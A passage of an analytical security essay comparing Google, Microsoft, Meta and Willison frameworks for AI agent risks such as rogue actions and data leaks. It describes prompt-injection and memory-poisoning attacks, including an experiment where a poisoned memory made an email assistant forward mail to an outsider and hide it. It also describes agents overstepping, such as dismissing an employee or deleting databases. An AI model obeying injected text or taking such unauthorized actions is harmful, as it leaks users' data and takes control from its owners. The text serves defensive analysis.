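*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) names two main risks and covers accidents as well as attacks. Rogue actions are "unintended, harmful, or policy-violating" things an agent does. Sensitive data disclosure is revealing private information without authorization.

Both risks come from the Secure AI Framework (SAIF), Google's general guidance on securing AI. The *SAIF Risk Map* contains 15 risks, most of which concern how companies build and run models, such as poisoned training data or model theft. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced a second version of the framework that October in *How we're securing the AI frontier*. The new version adds a map for agents, which describes only rogue actions and sensitive data disclosure. Google has donated the data behind its risk map to the Coalition for Secure AI,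 an industry alliance, so other companies may adopt the same categories.

### Differences between the definitions

Google words the two risks differently in the paper, in *Focus on Agents* (the page with the agent map), and in the *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, a questionnaire for security staff.

| Document | Rogue action | Sensitive data disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, May 2025 | Unintended, harmful or policy-violating behaviour | Unauthorized revelation of private information |
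| Agent map | An unintended action, whether accidental or malicious | Disclosure of private or confidential data through querying the model or agent |
| Self-assessment | An operation that does not match the user's intent | Revealing private, confidential or proprietary information to unauthorized parties |

The definitions of a rogue action lead to different results when the user is doing wrong. Suppose a customer gets an agent to issue a second refund by falsely claiming that the first never arrived. The agent has done what the user intended, so the refund isn't a rogue action under the self-assessment. It is one under the paper's definition if it breaks the company's refund policy.

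Adam Shostack reviews the paper as a threat model in Shostack + Friends' *Google's approach to AI Agents*, and asks whose intent an agent should follow. If Expedia uses Google's Gemini to buy a traveller's ticket, the agent could serve the traveller or someone else. Google chooses the user in its self-assessment, which leaves out some harm to the system's owner.

The definitions of disclosure differ less. The self-assessment gives "data exfiltration" as another name for it, while Díaz and colleagues treat exfiltration as one way disclosure happens. The paper's usage is more helpful, because "exfiltration" implies theft, and many leaks are accidental.

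### Sorting Google's own examples

Díaz and colleagues illustrate rogue actions with three cases. In the first, a malicious email manipulates an agent into leaking the user's data. In the second, a user asks an agent to "email Mike about the project update", and the agent picks the wrong Mike and sends him sensitive information. In the third, an agent misunderstands the buttons or forms on a complicated website and accidentally buys something or submits data.

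Two of these three rogue actions disclose sensitive data. The third, an accidental purchase or form submission, changes state without necessarily disclosing anything, though a form could pass private details to the website.

Chuvakin (2025), in the Google Cloud newsletter *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, gives examples that separate the two risks more clearly. In the rogue action example, a user asks an agent to set up a virtual machine, but an injected instruction makes it try to delete every database instead, and no data is leaked. In the disclosure example, an agent that writes reports from customer data retains some of the data and reveals it when a malicious user asks a follow-up question.

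The table sorts these and Google's other examples by what actually happens.

| Example | Google's heading | Does data leak? | Does the agent change anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious email makes the agent leak user data | Rogue action | Yes | Depends on the route |
| The agent emails the wrong Mike | Rogue action | Yes | Yes |
| The agent buys something by accident | Rogue action | No | Yes |
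| A hidden rule in a calendar invite opens the front door | Rogue action | No | Yes |
| The agent tries to delete all databases | Rogue action | No | Yes, unless something blocks it |
| The agent opens a web address with private data in it | Disclosure | Yes | No |
| The agent hides secrets in the message attached to a code change | Disclosure | Yes | Yes |
| The agent reveals retained customer data in an answer | Disclosure | Yes | No |

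All of the examples under disclosure leak data, but only some of those under rogue actions do. One event can easily be both, because "rogue action" describes the agent's conduct and "disclosure" describes what happened to the information.

This causes trouble for anyone who has to assign each incident to a single category. Suppose that in one year a company's agent sends ten emails with private information to the wrong people and deletes two folders by mistake. A reviewer who follows the paper's example about Mike would record twelve rogue actions and no disclosures, and a manager reading those figures would think the company had no problem with leaks. Another reviewer, going by the definitions, could record ten disclosures and two rogue actions.

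The choice of category can also affect which controls a team considers. Google's *Risks*, the general list for all AI systems, recommends user control and limits on permissions for rogue actions but not for disclosure. For disclosure, it recommends privacy technologies, management of user data and checks on the model's output. A reviewer who files the malicious email under disclosure alone and consults this list will find no advice to restrict what the agent can do. The choice makes little difference on the agent map, because Google applies all three of its agent controls to both risks. It is safer to assess each risk separately and allow an incident to have both labels.

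The split handles accidents well. Google divides rogue actions into accidental and malicious ones, and says accidental ones can come from mistakes in planning, in reasoning or in sensing the environment. If an agent misreads a vague request and deletes the wrong folder, that error has an obvious place in Google's scheme but not in ATLAS. It is still worth recording whether a rogue action was accidental or malicious, because screening incoming text for injected instructions does not prevent honest misunderstandings.

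### Whether a deletion is easier to undo than a leak

Díaz and colleagues call the damage from disclosure "often irreversible". They don't say the same of rogue actions in general, but their examples of "critical or irreversible" actions include deleting large amounts of data.

Google is probably right to single out disclosure, because a backup can restore deleted files but can't recall leaked ones. The harm also depends on what leaks and who receives it. A company can cancel a leaked password within minutes, making it worthless if nobody has used it yet, but a patient can't change a leaked diagnosis. A message sent to the wrong Mike may reach a colleague who deletes it when asked.

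Deletion is also one of the easier state changes to reverse. A false bank account number may divert a payment before anyone notices it. If a front door is opened, closing it again doesn't recover anything a burglar has already taken. A team deciding which actions need extra protection would do better to consider each one individually than to assume that everything under one heading is worse.

Google's bug bounties rank the two harms in the opposite order. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the program, launched in October 2025, pays up to $20,000 for reporting an attack that modifies a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Google Search, and up to $15,000 for reporting one that steals sensitive data. These amounts are weak evidence about harm, since a bounty also reflects how much a company wants a particular kind of report.

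TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that the top category in Google's bounty program covers attacks that alter a victim's account or data and have "a clear security impact". This is much narrower than a rogue action, because it requires both an attacker and a change of state. Google's earlier bounty criteria were similar, accepting reports of manipulated training data only if the model's output then changed the state of a victim's account or data (Google, 2023). The bounty program therefore separates changes from leaks more clearly than the paper does, but it leaves out accidents. Google asks people to report alignment problems through feedback in the product instead.

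### The three principles

Díaz and colleagues recommend controls under three principles. The first is that agents must have well-defined human controllers. The system must identify which people control an agent and distinguish their instructions from the agent's other input. If a team shares an agent, one member should not be able to accidentally trigger actions that affect another. A person must also confirm critical or irreversible actions, such as deleting large amounts of data, authorizing a significant payment or changing security settings.

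In *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security*, the software developer Willison (2025) objects that the wording of Díaz and colleagues' paper implies a solution that doesn't exist. They concede elsewhere in the paper that current LLMs do not rigorously separate instructions from data. The confirmation step therefore has to work even when the model mistakes an attacker's text for the user's.

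The paper's three examples of actions to confirm are all state changes. None is a leak, even though the authors regard leaks as the damage that is often irreversible. It isn't clear that the email to Mike would need confirmation under this principle. Google's other documents set different thresholds:

- On the agent map, the user approves any action that alters user data or acts on the user's behalf. This would include the email.
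- In the self-assessment, the user has the final word on "state-changing or irreversible actions with high consequences". This would include the email only if somebody had decided in advance that sending mail has high consequences.

The agent map's rule catches the most mistakes but would also produce the most prompts. Willison warns of "prompt fatigue", in which people click "yes" to everything, and prefers prompts only for risky actions.

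The second principle is that an agent's powers must have limits. Google goes further than ordinary least privilege by wanting permissions to change with the task. A general-purpose agent might be able to delete files in some tasks, but not while helping with creative writing. Users must be able to inspect and revoke the agent's permissions, and the agent must not be able to extend them beyond what someone has authorized in advance.

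Willison finds it hard to see how changing permissions would work in practice. The system has to work out what the task is, and if it uses another AI model to do this, an injected instruction could influence that model too. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a partial solution from Google, in which a second model checks each action the browser's agent proposes against the user's goal. This model receives information about the action but no unfiltered web content, so an attacker can't give it instructions directly through a web page. The attacker could still try to make the first model propose a harmful action that looks appropriate.

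Chrome's design also keeps two lists of websites for each task, one of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may click and type as well. The first release tracked only the second list.

The third principle is that people must be able to observe an agent's actions and planning. Developers should log the agent's inputs, its tool calls and their arguments, and its outputs. They should also label every possible action as read-only or state-changing and record whether it handles sensitive data.

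The sensitive-data label is necessary because a read-only action can still leak data. Even with both labels, a rule has to depend on the order of the calls. Otherwise, an agent could look up a customer and then request a public web page with the customer's details in the URL.

Administrators can use labels to write one rule for many tools. For example, Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* explains how to block every tool that lacks a read-only label.

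### The policy engine

The labels feed into a policy engine like the one OWASP recommends in its 2026 list. Google's rules can depend on whether the action is irreversible, whether it involves money and whether the agent has recently read untrusted data. The engine then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user.

Díaz and colleagues give a spending limit as an example. The engine blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm one between $100 and $500. They don't say what happens below $100, but presumably the purchase goes through.

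| Requested purchase | What the engine does | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | Allows it | The user never wanted the item |
| $250 | Asks the user | The user approves without reading |
| $800 | Blocks it | The user did want the item |

The rule depends only on the amount, so it works equally well whether a bad purchase results from an attacker or a misread web page. It limits the cost of a single bad purchase but doesn't distinguish bad purchases from good ones. It also treats each purchase separately, so an attacker who gets the agent to make ten purchases of $95 spends $950 without triggering a prompt. Preventing that requires a limit on the running total, like the circuit breakers in OWASP's 2026 draft.

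Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line tool for using its models, includes a policy engine that controls what the agent can do. According to the engine's documentation, *Policy engine*, the tool generally lets the agent read files without asking but asks the user before it writes a file or runs a command. If no user is present, the engine treats "ask" as "block". An administrator's rules override the user's, and both override the built-in ones.

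The documentation's first example also shows how easily a rule can be too narrow. It blocks any command that starts with "rm -rf", which on many systems deletes a folder and everything in it. "rm -fr" does the same thing but doesn't match the rule. Normally the user would still get a prompt, because the built-in rules require approval for all commands. But "rm -fr" would run in the mode that approves everything automatically, which Google tells people to use with extreme caution.

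### What fixed rules cannot distinguish

Díaz and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in policy engines. Writing complete rules for a large range of actions is complicated and hard to scale. Rules also lack context, so they can block a legitimate action or allow a harmful one that nobody anticipated.

Their example is an agent that reads a document and then sends an email. This is correct if the user asked it to send a summary to a colleague, but it is data theft if the agent is following an instruction injected into the document to send the contents to a stranger. Because both cases involve the same actions in the same order, a rule against sending after reading would also stop the agent from emailing summaries, while a rule allowing it would permit the theft. Asking the user to approve each email leaves the decision to someone who may have stopped reading the prompts.

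Google's paper also suggests a rule requiring approval before the agent emails outsiders if it has just processed data from a known suspicious source. This would help with some attacks, but an attacker can get around it by using an address that nobody has flagged yet. It also wouldn't stop the agent from emailing the wrong Mike, because that mistake doesn't involve a suspicious source.

The most drastic state changes are easier for a policy engine to recognise. "Delete all databases" looks dangerous from the request alone, whatever the user asked for. Smaller changes are as hard to judge as emails, because a request to delete last year's drafts and one to delete this year's contracts may differ only in the folder name.

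For cases that depend on context, Google adds a second layer of defences that use AI models. It trains its models on examples of attacks, uses smaller models to look for injected instructions, and may have a model predict whether a plan will end badly. Díaz and colleagues say these methods offer no guarantees and are inadequate on their own for critical or irreversible actions. Willison doubts that defences without guarantees are worth adding. That seems too strict. A filter that stops most attacks reduces the number that reach the policy engine, which is useful as long as nobody relaxes the fixed rules because of it.

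Google has since added a product for this problem that checks every proposed tool call. According to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, it denies any call that breaks a rule written in ordinary language or departs from the user's intent. UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* credits the design to Eugene Bagdasarian and Lillian Tsai. In principle, such a check could allow the summary and stop the theft, because the user asked only for the summary. But a model presumably has to interpret the user's request and the written rules, so the check is probably less predictable than a $500 limit.

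### Excessive agency in Google's Android guidance

Google's guidance for Android developers, *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, uses OWASP's term in its title instead of Google's own vocabulary. In it, Google warns that an attacker could make an LLM delete files, send out private data, make purchases or run resource-intensive operations until the app stops responding. The guidance thus treats rogue actions and sensitive data disclosure, the two main risks in Google's paper, as consequences of the same weakness. However, the index to this guidance, *Mitigate AI risks in your app*, has a separate entry for sensitive information disclosure.

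An LLM has excessive agency as soon as a developer gives it more power than it needs, while a rogue action occurs only once the agent has done something. A note-taking app whose LLM has an unnecessary delete function has excessive agency even if the LLM never deletes anything. A file manager needs to delete files, so if its LLM deletes the wrong one, that is a rogue action but not necessarily excessive agency under the definition in Android's guidance. OWASP's definition is broader because it also includes a lack of outside checks as a root cause.

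Google says on its agent map that excessive functionality or permissions increase the risk and reach of rogue actions. A developer could therefore use OWASP's term, "excessive agency", when reviewing an app's design and Google's term, "rogue actions", when recording what went wrong.

The Android advice mostly follows OWASP's and adds that an app should request the minimum Android permissions. But it omits logging and monitoring, which OWASP recommends and Google's third principle requires. A developer who read only the Android page would learn how to limit a mistaken deletion, but would not be told to record what the agent deleted. The page also concentrates on attackers who trick the model, although its definition includes unintended actions.

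## Microsoft's failure modes for agents

Microsoft also uses the term "excessive agency", but as one of 27 ways an agent can fail. The company's AI Red Team published the list in April 2025 and added to it in June 2026.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis to find the weak points of a design before it fails. They ask how each part could fail, what would happen as a result, and which controls would prevent or catch the failure. In a car, a worn brake pad is a failure mode and a longer stopping distance is its effect. Many teams also score each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. Microsoft's taxonomy lists failures without scoring or ranking them.

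Because agents vary too much to share one list of parts, Microsoft started from five abilities that most agents have at least some of: acting on their own, observing their surroundings, changing their surroundings, remembering, and working with other agents. The team interviewed outside developers, consulted groups across the company, reviewed code and threat models, and attacked existing systems to make them fail. It also considered agents not yet built.

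Microsoft has given two accounts of how much its taxonomy drew on testing and how much on prediction. Its 2025 announcement listed first the failures its red team had found in the company's own agents. A year later, Microsoft called version 1.0 "largely forward-looking". Both accounts can be true, but the later one suggests that many of the 27 entries were informed guesses.

### Security or safety, new or already known

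Microsoft divides the failure modes into security failures and safety failures. A security failure causes a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. A safety failure affects the responsible use of AI and typically harms users or society, for example by giving one group of people worse service. Microsoft also separates failures that are new to agents, such as an impostor joining a group of agents, from failures already known from other AI systems that matter more in agents.

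Excessive agency, incorrect permissions and function compromise all count as known security failures.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Microsoft's example | Harm in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive agency | Poor scoping and direction lead the agent to act beyond what people expect of it | A manager asks an HR agent for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent dismisses the employee | State change |
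| Incorrect permissions | The agent can see or do more than its user can, and an attacker exploits the difference | An agent that turns confidential HR data into task lists reveals the data as well | Leak |
| Function compromise | An attacker takes over a tool, or uses its responses to steer the agent | An attacker changes the address to which a tool sends documents | Leak |

OWASP counts surplus permissions as a root cause of excessive agency, while Microsoft gives them a separate entry. The HR agent that dismissed the employee shows why this separation is awkward. The agent had access to every function of the HR system, but Microsoft measures incorrect permissions against what the user may do, and the manager may well have had the right to dismiss staff. If so, the agent had no more power than its user, and MITRE's rule that an agent should never have more access than the person it acts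 for would not have prevented the dismissal. OWASP's test would have prevented it, because an agent that gives advice doesn't need a function for ending someone's employment.

The boundary between security and safety is harder to defend. Microsoft classifies two accidental deletions as safety failures. In one, an agent has to add entries to a database that is nearly full, so it deletes all the existing entries to make room. In the other, a user who is discussing a single record says "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table. Both deletions cause a loss of integrity and availability, which Microsoft defines as a security failure. The team may have chosen safety because neither case involves an attacker, but the HR agent case doesn't involve one either, and it is classified under security.

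This affects what readers will find in each half. The table below sorts all 27 failure modes by the harm in Microsoft's example of each. As with OWASP's examples earlier, sending out stolen data counts only as a leak.

| Group | Failure modes | Leak | State change | Neither, or not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, security | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Known, security | 10 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| New, safety | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
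| Known, safety | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| All | 27 | 8 | 4 | 15 |

Seven of the eight leaks are under security, and three of the four state changes are under safety. The third of these safety examples is a laboratory agent that invents a melting point and damages equipment by overheating it. The last column is large because many examples involve biased or distressing output, overloaded systems, or an attacker who gains control for no stated purpose. A few of these classifications are debatable, but the pattern would remain if one or two changed. A security team that reads only the security half will see one unauthorized change, the dismissal, and could easily conclude that agents mostly endanger data.

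### The separate list of effects

Microsoft lists the effects of failure separately from the failure modes. There are eight:

- **Agent misalignment:** the agent pursues a purpose its user or creator does not want, by accident or because of an attack.
- **Agent action abuse:** an attacker uses the agent's ability to act for a malicious task.
- **Agent denial of service:** the agent can no longer do its job.
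- **Incorrect decision-making:** a person or the system makes a bad decision because of faulty information or a faulty process.
- **User trust erosion:** people lose confidence in a system or organization.
- **Impact outside the intended environment:** the agent affects something beyond the boundaries set for it.
- **User harm:** the agent hurts its user, physically, psychologically or in some other way.
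- **Knowledge loss:** people or organizations lose knowledge or skills.

None of these effects is data leakage. Microsoft mentions exfiltration only as a further harm that action abuse can cause, and action abuse requires an attacker. If an agent mistakenly shows someone a colleague's medical file, the closest listed effects are probably incorrect decision-making and the resulting loss of trust.

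Microsoft's taxonomy also has no separate effect category for unauthorized changes. The dismissal could count as misalignment or incorrect decision-making. It doesn't clearly count as user harm, because the manager was the user and the employee was the person harmed.

Microsoft also matches effects only to the ten failure modes that are new to agents. Excessive agency is a known failure, so its entry refers to "a range of potential impact areas" without specifying them. The existing matches don't help much either, because all six new security failures have the same six effects and no failure mode is matched with impact outside the intended environment. For the agent that emptied the database, Microsoft lists user harm and loss of trust but not the loss of the data.

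### One cause, several harms

The list of effects is patchy, but keeping it separate from the causes is still a good idea. Some invented cases with the HR agent show the advantage:

| Cause | Leak | Unauthorized change | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive agency | The agent emails an employee's reviews to the whole team to ask for ideas | It dismisses the employee | It dismisses the employee and emails the team the reasons |
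| Indirect prompt injection | Text hidden in a complaint makes the agent send a personnel file to an outsider | The text makes it dismiss the person named in the complaint | The text makes it do both |
| Misinterpretation of instructions | The manager asks for one Sam's file and gets another's | The manager says to let Sam go at three o'clock, and the agent dismisses Sam | The agent dismisses Sam and sends the explanation to the other Sam |

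A reviewer can't infer the harm from the cause alone, or the cause from the harm, and both matter when choosing a control. Removing the dismissal function would prevent every dismissal in the table, whatever the cause, but none of the emails. A filter for injected text would help with both harms, but only in the cases that begin with the complaint.

A single ranked list can't do this, because each entry gets only one position. OWASP ranked Excessive Agency third in 2026, and that rank covers both the leaks and the changes. With separate columns for cause and effect, a reviewer could also record the mail assistant's leak once, instead of under two of OWASP's headings.

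Safety Margins' *A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure* goes further by separating the cause, the event and the impact. It criticizes many companies for listing causes, such as prompt injection, as risks in their AI risk registers, the inventories they use to track risks. The risk is what the cause leads to, such as an unauthorized action or stolen data.

By that standard, Microsoft's taxonomy lists causes and impacts but mostly omits the events between them. For example, "user trust erosion" is an impact that could result from a leaked file or a deleted one. A team using the taxonomy can fill this gap by asking whether each failure mode could expose data in their system, change something, or both.

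According to SC Media, Microsoft's red team earlier recorded its operations using a scheme that covered the system, the person involved, the techniques, the weakness and the downstream impact. The person could be an attacker or an ordinary user, so the scheme could record accidents as well as attacks.

### An email assistant with a poisoned memory

Version 1.0 includes one experiment on memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information or instructions in an agent's memory. The researchers built an email assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4o, gave it tools for reading and writing a searchable memory, and let it decide what to store.

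The attack began with an email describing a supposed new procedure, under which the assistant should forward correspondence about the company's code to an outside address. The assistant stored the procedure in the part of its memory meant for facts. When a harmless email about the code arrived later, the assistant searched its memory for the subject, found the procedure and followed it. The attacker didn't need to take part in the later conversation.

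The researchers used 30 test emails, ten for each of the assistant's three options: reply, ignore, or notify its owner. All ten that called for a reply were about internal code. The attack succeeded in 4 cases out of 10. It failed in the others because the assistant answered without checking its memory.

They then added a line to the assistant's standing instructions telling it to search its memory before answering any email. A developer might well write the same line to get better-informed replies. The assistant then searched its memory every time, and the success rate rose above 80%.

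These figures are rough. Even if the ten emails were independent trials, 4 successes would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Microsoft doesn't say how many emails or runs the higher figure covers. The explanation for the increase is more convincing than the numbers, because the researchers could see whether the assistant had searched its memory. At the original 40% success rate, most of the failures therefore happened because the assistant hadn't read the instruction, not because the model had resisted the attack.

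Microsoft measured a leak, counting a run as a success when the assistant forwarded mail to the outsider. But the attack also depended on an unauthorized change, the false procedure in the assistant's memory. Microsoft did not test whether a poisoned memory could make the assistant delete mail or accept a fraudulent invoice. Those attacks would be the same up to the last tool call, but their success rates might differ because a model may refuse to delete something more or less often than it refuses to forward it.

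Microsoft suggests two defences for the memory. Something outside the assistant should authenticate or validate each new memory before the assistant stores it, and the system should check that a memory is relevant and accurate before the assistant acts on it. Both checks come before the tool call, so they would work against a deletion as well as a leak. A rule that the assistant may forward mail only to company addresses would have stopped this attack but not a deletion.

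The owner would have had trouble noticing the attack. Microsoft saw no obvious change in how the assistant handled unrelated email. In some runs the assistant mentioned the forwarding in its reply, which made the attack easy to spot, but rewording the instruction prevented this.

### Version 2.0

Microsoft gave four reasons for revising the taxonomy in June 2026. Open-source agents had spread quickly, especially OpenClaw, and an audit soon after OpenClaw's launch found 512 vulnerabilities in it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools, had become widespread, and researchers had catalogued 99 flaws in MCP-related software during 2025. Agents that operate a computer through its screen had moved from research into products. Finally, the red team had spent twelve months testing agents already in use.

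The revision added seven failure modes:

| New failure mode | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A third-party component, such as a plugin or prompt template, contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that seem to fit the task redirect the agent to a different goal |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims an identity or permissions it doesn't have, and the coordinating agent believes it |
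| Computer use agent visual attack | Something on the screen looks innocent to people but contains instructions for the agent |
| Session context contamination | Information planted early in a long session biases what the agent does later |
| MCP / plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the way these protocols describe tools and trust the servers that provide them |
| Capability / architecture disclosure | The agent reveals how it works, such as the names of its tools or the rules for when it asks for approval |

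Only the last of these seven failure modes is defined by its harm, which is a leak of information about the agent rather than customer data. Microsoft says this information made many of its most serious attacks possible. The other six are causes that could lead to a leak, an unauthorized change or both, so none of the seven is defined as an unauthorized change.

Microsoft compares trust escalation to the confused deputy problem. Trust escalation also resembles the two-agent refund case proposed for OWASP's list, except that the finance agent in that case trusted a support agent that had not misrepresented itself. For high-risk systems, Microsoft recommends verifying each agent's identity with cryptography, which would stop an impostor but not that refund.

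The entry on excessive agency seems to have changed little. Microsoft's announcement of version 2.0 doesn't mention it and describes additions to the list but no removals, so the 2025 entry is presumably still included. None of the seven additions concerns an agent that simply has too much power. Almost all of them assume an adversary, though an agent can disclose how it works to anyone who asks directly.

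The new advice on human approval is more relevant to excessive agency than the new failure modes. Microsoft wants stricter approval for actions that are harder to reverse or could do more damage. Fixed rules should determine when the agent must ask for approval, and software should split a combined action into its parts before showing it to the approver. The request should describe the actual tool calls rather than repeat the agent's account of them. In the HR agent example, the manager would then see a request to end a named person's employment instead of one to "resolve the performance issue".

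Ranking actions by reversibility could also work for leaks if teams apply it to information as well as records. A team that considers email routine may put it in the lowest tier, even if the agent could email a personnel file to an outsider.

### What the red-team evidence supports

Microsoft reports that human approval was the control its red team bypassed most consistently. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the company's Copilot Cowork product still requires explicit approval for sensitive actions, and its developer tools support approval gates for irreversible ones.

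The finding comes from one company's red team engagements. Microsoft describes the results in phrases such as "very high frequency" and doesn't say how many engagements it counted, which systems they covered or how it chose them. The transparency report gives a total of more than 100 operations in 2025, about one and a half times as many as the year before. That total covers new, high-impact AI technology in general, so it isn't the number of agents tested. It also covers a calendar year, while the twelve months behind version 2.0 probably ran into 2026. The red team was more specific in the title of an earlier paper, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*.

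Without these numbers, nobody can tell how weak human approval is compared with other controls. Suppose the testers got around approval in 24 of the 30 agents that asked for it, and escaped the sandbox in all five agents that ran in one. Approval would be the control they defeated most often, but the sandbox would have failed at a higher rate. Approval may stand out because it is common, or because testers look for it.

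The results also don't show how often such attacks happen outside the laboratory. Red teamers are skilled, have time, and may know more about the system than a criminal would. The team chooses technology that is new and high-stakes, so its targets are not typical of the agents that other companies run. The finding is therefore poor evidence of how often approval fails. But it is good evidence that approval can fail in practice, because the testers worked on agents in real use and Microsoft had little to gain commercially from reporting a weak safeguard in its own products.

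Microsoft also says the year's work "falsified" some of version 1.0's predictions, but it doesn't identify them in its announcement. If it did, a team with limited time could give those failure modes less attention.

The findings contain almost nothing about the difference between leaks and changes. The serious outcomes Microsoft names are exfiltration and lateral movement. The testers may have focused on these because theft is easier to demonstrate safely than deletion.

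Red teaming is also a poor way to study accidents, because it aims to find out what an attacker could achieve. The HR agent, for example, dismissed an employee after a manager asked an ordinary question. To learn how often such accidents happen, Microsoft would need records of agents in everyday use, including cases where someone noticed the mistake and quietly reversed it.

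## Models based on an agent's capabilities: Willison, Meta and AWS

A developer can foresee some accidents without incident records by checking what the agent can do. Checking the HR agent's tools, for example, would have shown that it could dismiss people. Willison, Meta and AWS have each published a model that starts from an agent's capabilities instead of a list of threats. Willison's model concerns stolen data, AWS's mainly concerns changes the agent makes, and Meta's covers both.

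### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three capabilities in one agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry stolen data

An agent with all three capabilities can read an attacker's instruction, fetch the data and send it out. A single tool can supply all three. Willison's example is a GitHub tool that connects to agents through MCP. It could read public issues, which anyone can file, access the user's private code, and publish proposed changes that the attacker could read. MCP also encourages people to mix tools from different sources, so a user can assemble the trifecta from tools that are each harmless alone.

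Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. The safe course is to remove one of the capabilities. The easiest to remove is usually the ability to send data out, according to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a page of later posts on the subject.

Removing one capability from the trifecta stops data theft but may leave the agent able to do other damage. For example, an agent that tidies a company's shared folder might read documents that outsiders upload but have no way to send anything out. An instruction hidden in one of those documents can still make it delete the folder. Similarly, if an agent pays invoices that arrive by email but has no access to private data, a forged invoice can still make it pay a criminal.

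In one of Willison's own examples, an attacker's email asks an assistant to forward its owner's password reset messages and then delete them from the inbox. The trifecta covers the forwarding but not the deletion, a harmful change that presumably hides the theft. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, acknowledges that the model "only covers the risk of data exfiltration" and that injection can lead to worse harm.

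OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting available since June 2026, has the same limit. It restricts outgoing network requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI says injected text can still reach ChatGPT and affect its behaviour, so users still need other protection against unwanted changes.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts the trifecta to cover changes as well. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

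- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should not run on its own. It needs supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

Meta counts properties per session because a new session starts with an empty context window (the text that the model takes into account), which removes any instructions from an attacker. However, an agent with long-term memory can reload those instructions, as the email assistant in Microsoft's experiment did, so developers should treat that memory as untrusted input.

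The name comes from a 2019 guideline for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, quotes its rule that programmers should pick no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Chromium's programmers can avoid the unsafe language by writing in a safer one. Agent developers have no equivalent option because every LLM is susceptible to injection. They can only restrict what the agent reads, what it can access and what it does.

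### The three pairs

Meta gives an example of an agent for each permitted pair. The last column below adds a harmful change that could still happen.

| Pair | Meta's example | How Meta restricts the missing property | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A travel assistant searches the web and holds the user's private details | A person confirms every action, such as paying a deposit, and the assistant opens only addresses from trusted sources | The user approves a deposit for the wrong hotel |
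| A and C | A research assistant fills in forms and contacts any website | Its browser runs in a sandbox with no logged-in accounts, and it gets little private information | An injected instruction makes it file a false complaint through a public form |
| B and C | A coding agent changes a company's live systems | A filter checks who wrote each piece of data before the agent reads it, and people review what the filter wrongly blocks | The agent misunderstands a task and deletes a live database |

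The travel assistant still makes reservations and pays deposits, so Meta treats human approval as removing property C. Meta also requires at least this approval for an agent with all three properties. The same design could therefore count as an agent with two properties or as a supervised agent with three.

Meta also applies each pair of properties to an email assistant that a spam message tries to make steal data. The developer could let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, run it in a test environment with no real mail, or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The first two designs would also prevent an injected instruction from deleting real mail. The third restricts only sending, like the draft review in OWASP's mail scenario. But an assistant that can delete mail without approval still has property C, so a developer who applies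 the rule rather than just copying the example should notice the problem.

Meta's advice on switching pairs partway through a session has a similar gap. An agent might start on the open web and then move to internal systems with its communication disabled. The web text is still in its context, so the agent now combines untrustworthy input with access to sensitive systems. It can't send data out, but it could still delete an internal record. To satisfy the rule, the developer would also have to stop the agent from making changes.

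### Willison's objection and Meta's reply

Willison liked the Rule of Two because it covered state changes, but he soon objected that Meta's diagram labelled every combination of two properties "safe". He pointed out that an agent with untrustworthy input and the ability to change state can do harm even without access to private systems or data. Making an exception for that pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

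Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, not only private ones. In his account, an agent without B, such as one in a tight sandbox, can write and communicate freely, but only with systems that don't matter to its user's security. Meta also changed the label on the pairs from "safe" to "lower risk".

The reply answers most of the objection. On this reading, the company's bank account is a sensitive system, so the invoice agent has property B. That gives it all three properties, and it needs supervision. But the reply also means that B and C overlap, since an agent that can change something important necessarily has access to a sensitive system. For harmful changes, the rule is then simply that an agent that reads untrustworthy text should not change anything important without supervision.

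Developers could miss this because Meta's diagram illustrates property B mostly with things an attacker would want to read, such as private user data, company secrets and source code. The developer of a refund agent that never opens a customer's record might conclude from those examples that the agent lacks B.

Willison's objection still holds for harm to other people. Ayzenberg's definition concerns the security of the agent's user, but a false complaint harms the person it accuses. Meta lists the spread of spam among the problems the rule does not solve, so "lower risk" is a fairer label than "safe".

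### Two incidents cited against the rule

Noma Security, which sells protection for agents, argues that real incidents have broken the Rule of Two. Security Boulevard's *The Half of Agent Security You're Not Governing* (2026) reports two examples, the attempt to compromise Amazon's Q extension and the failure of Replit's coding agent.

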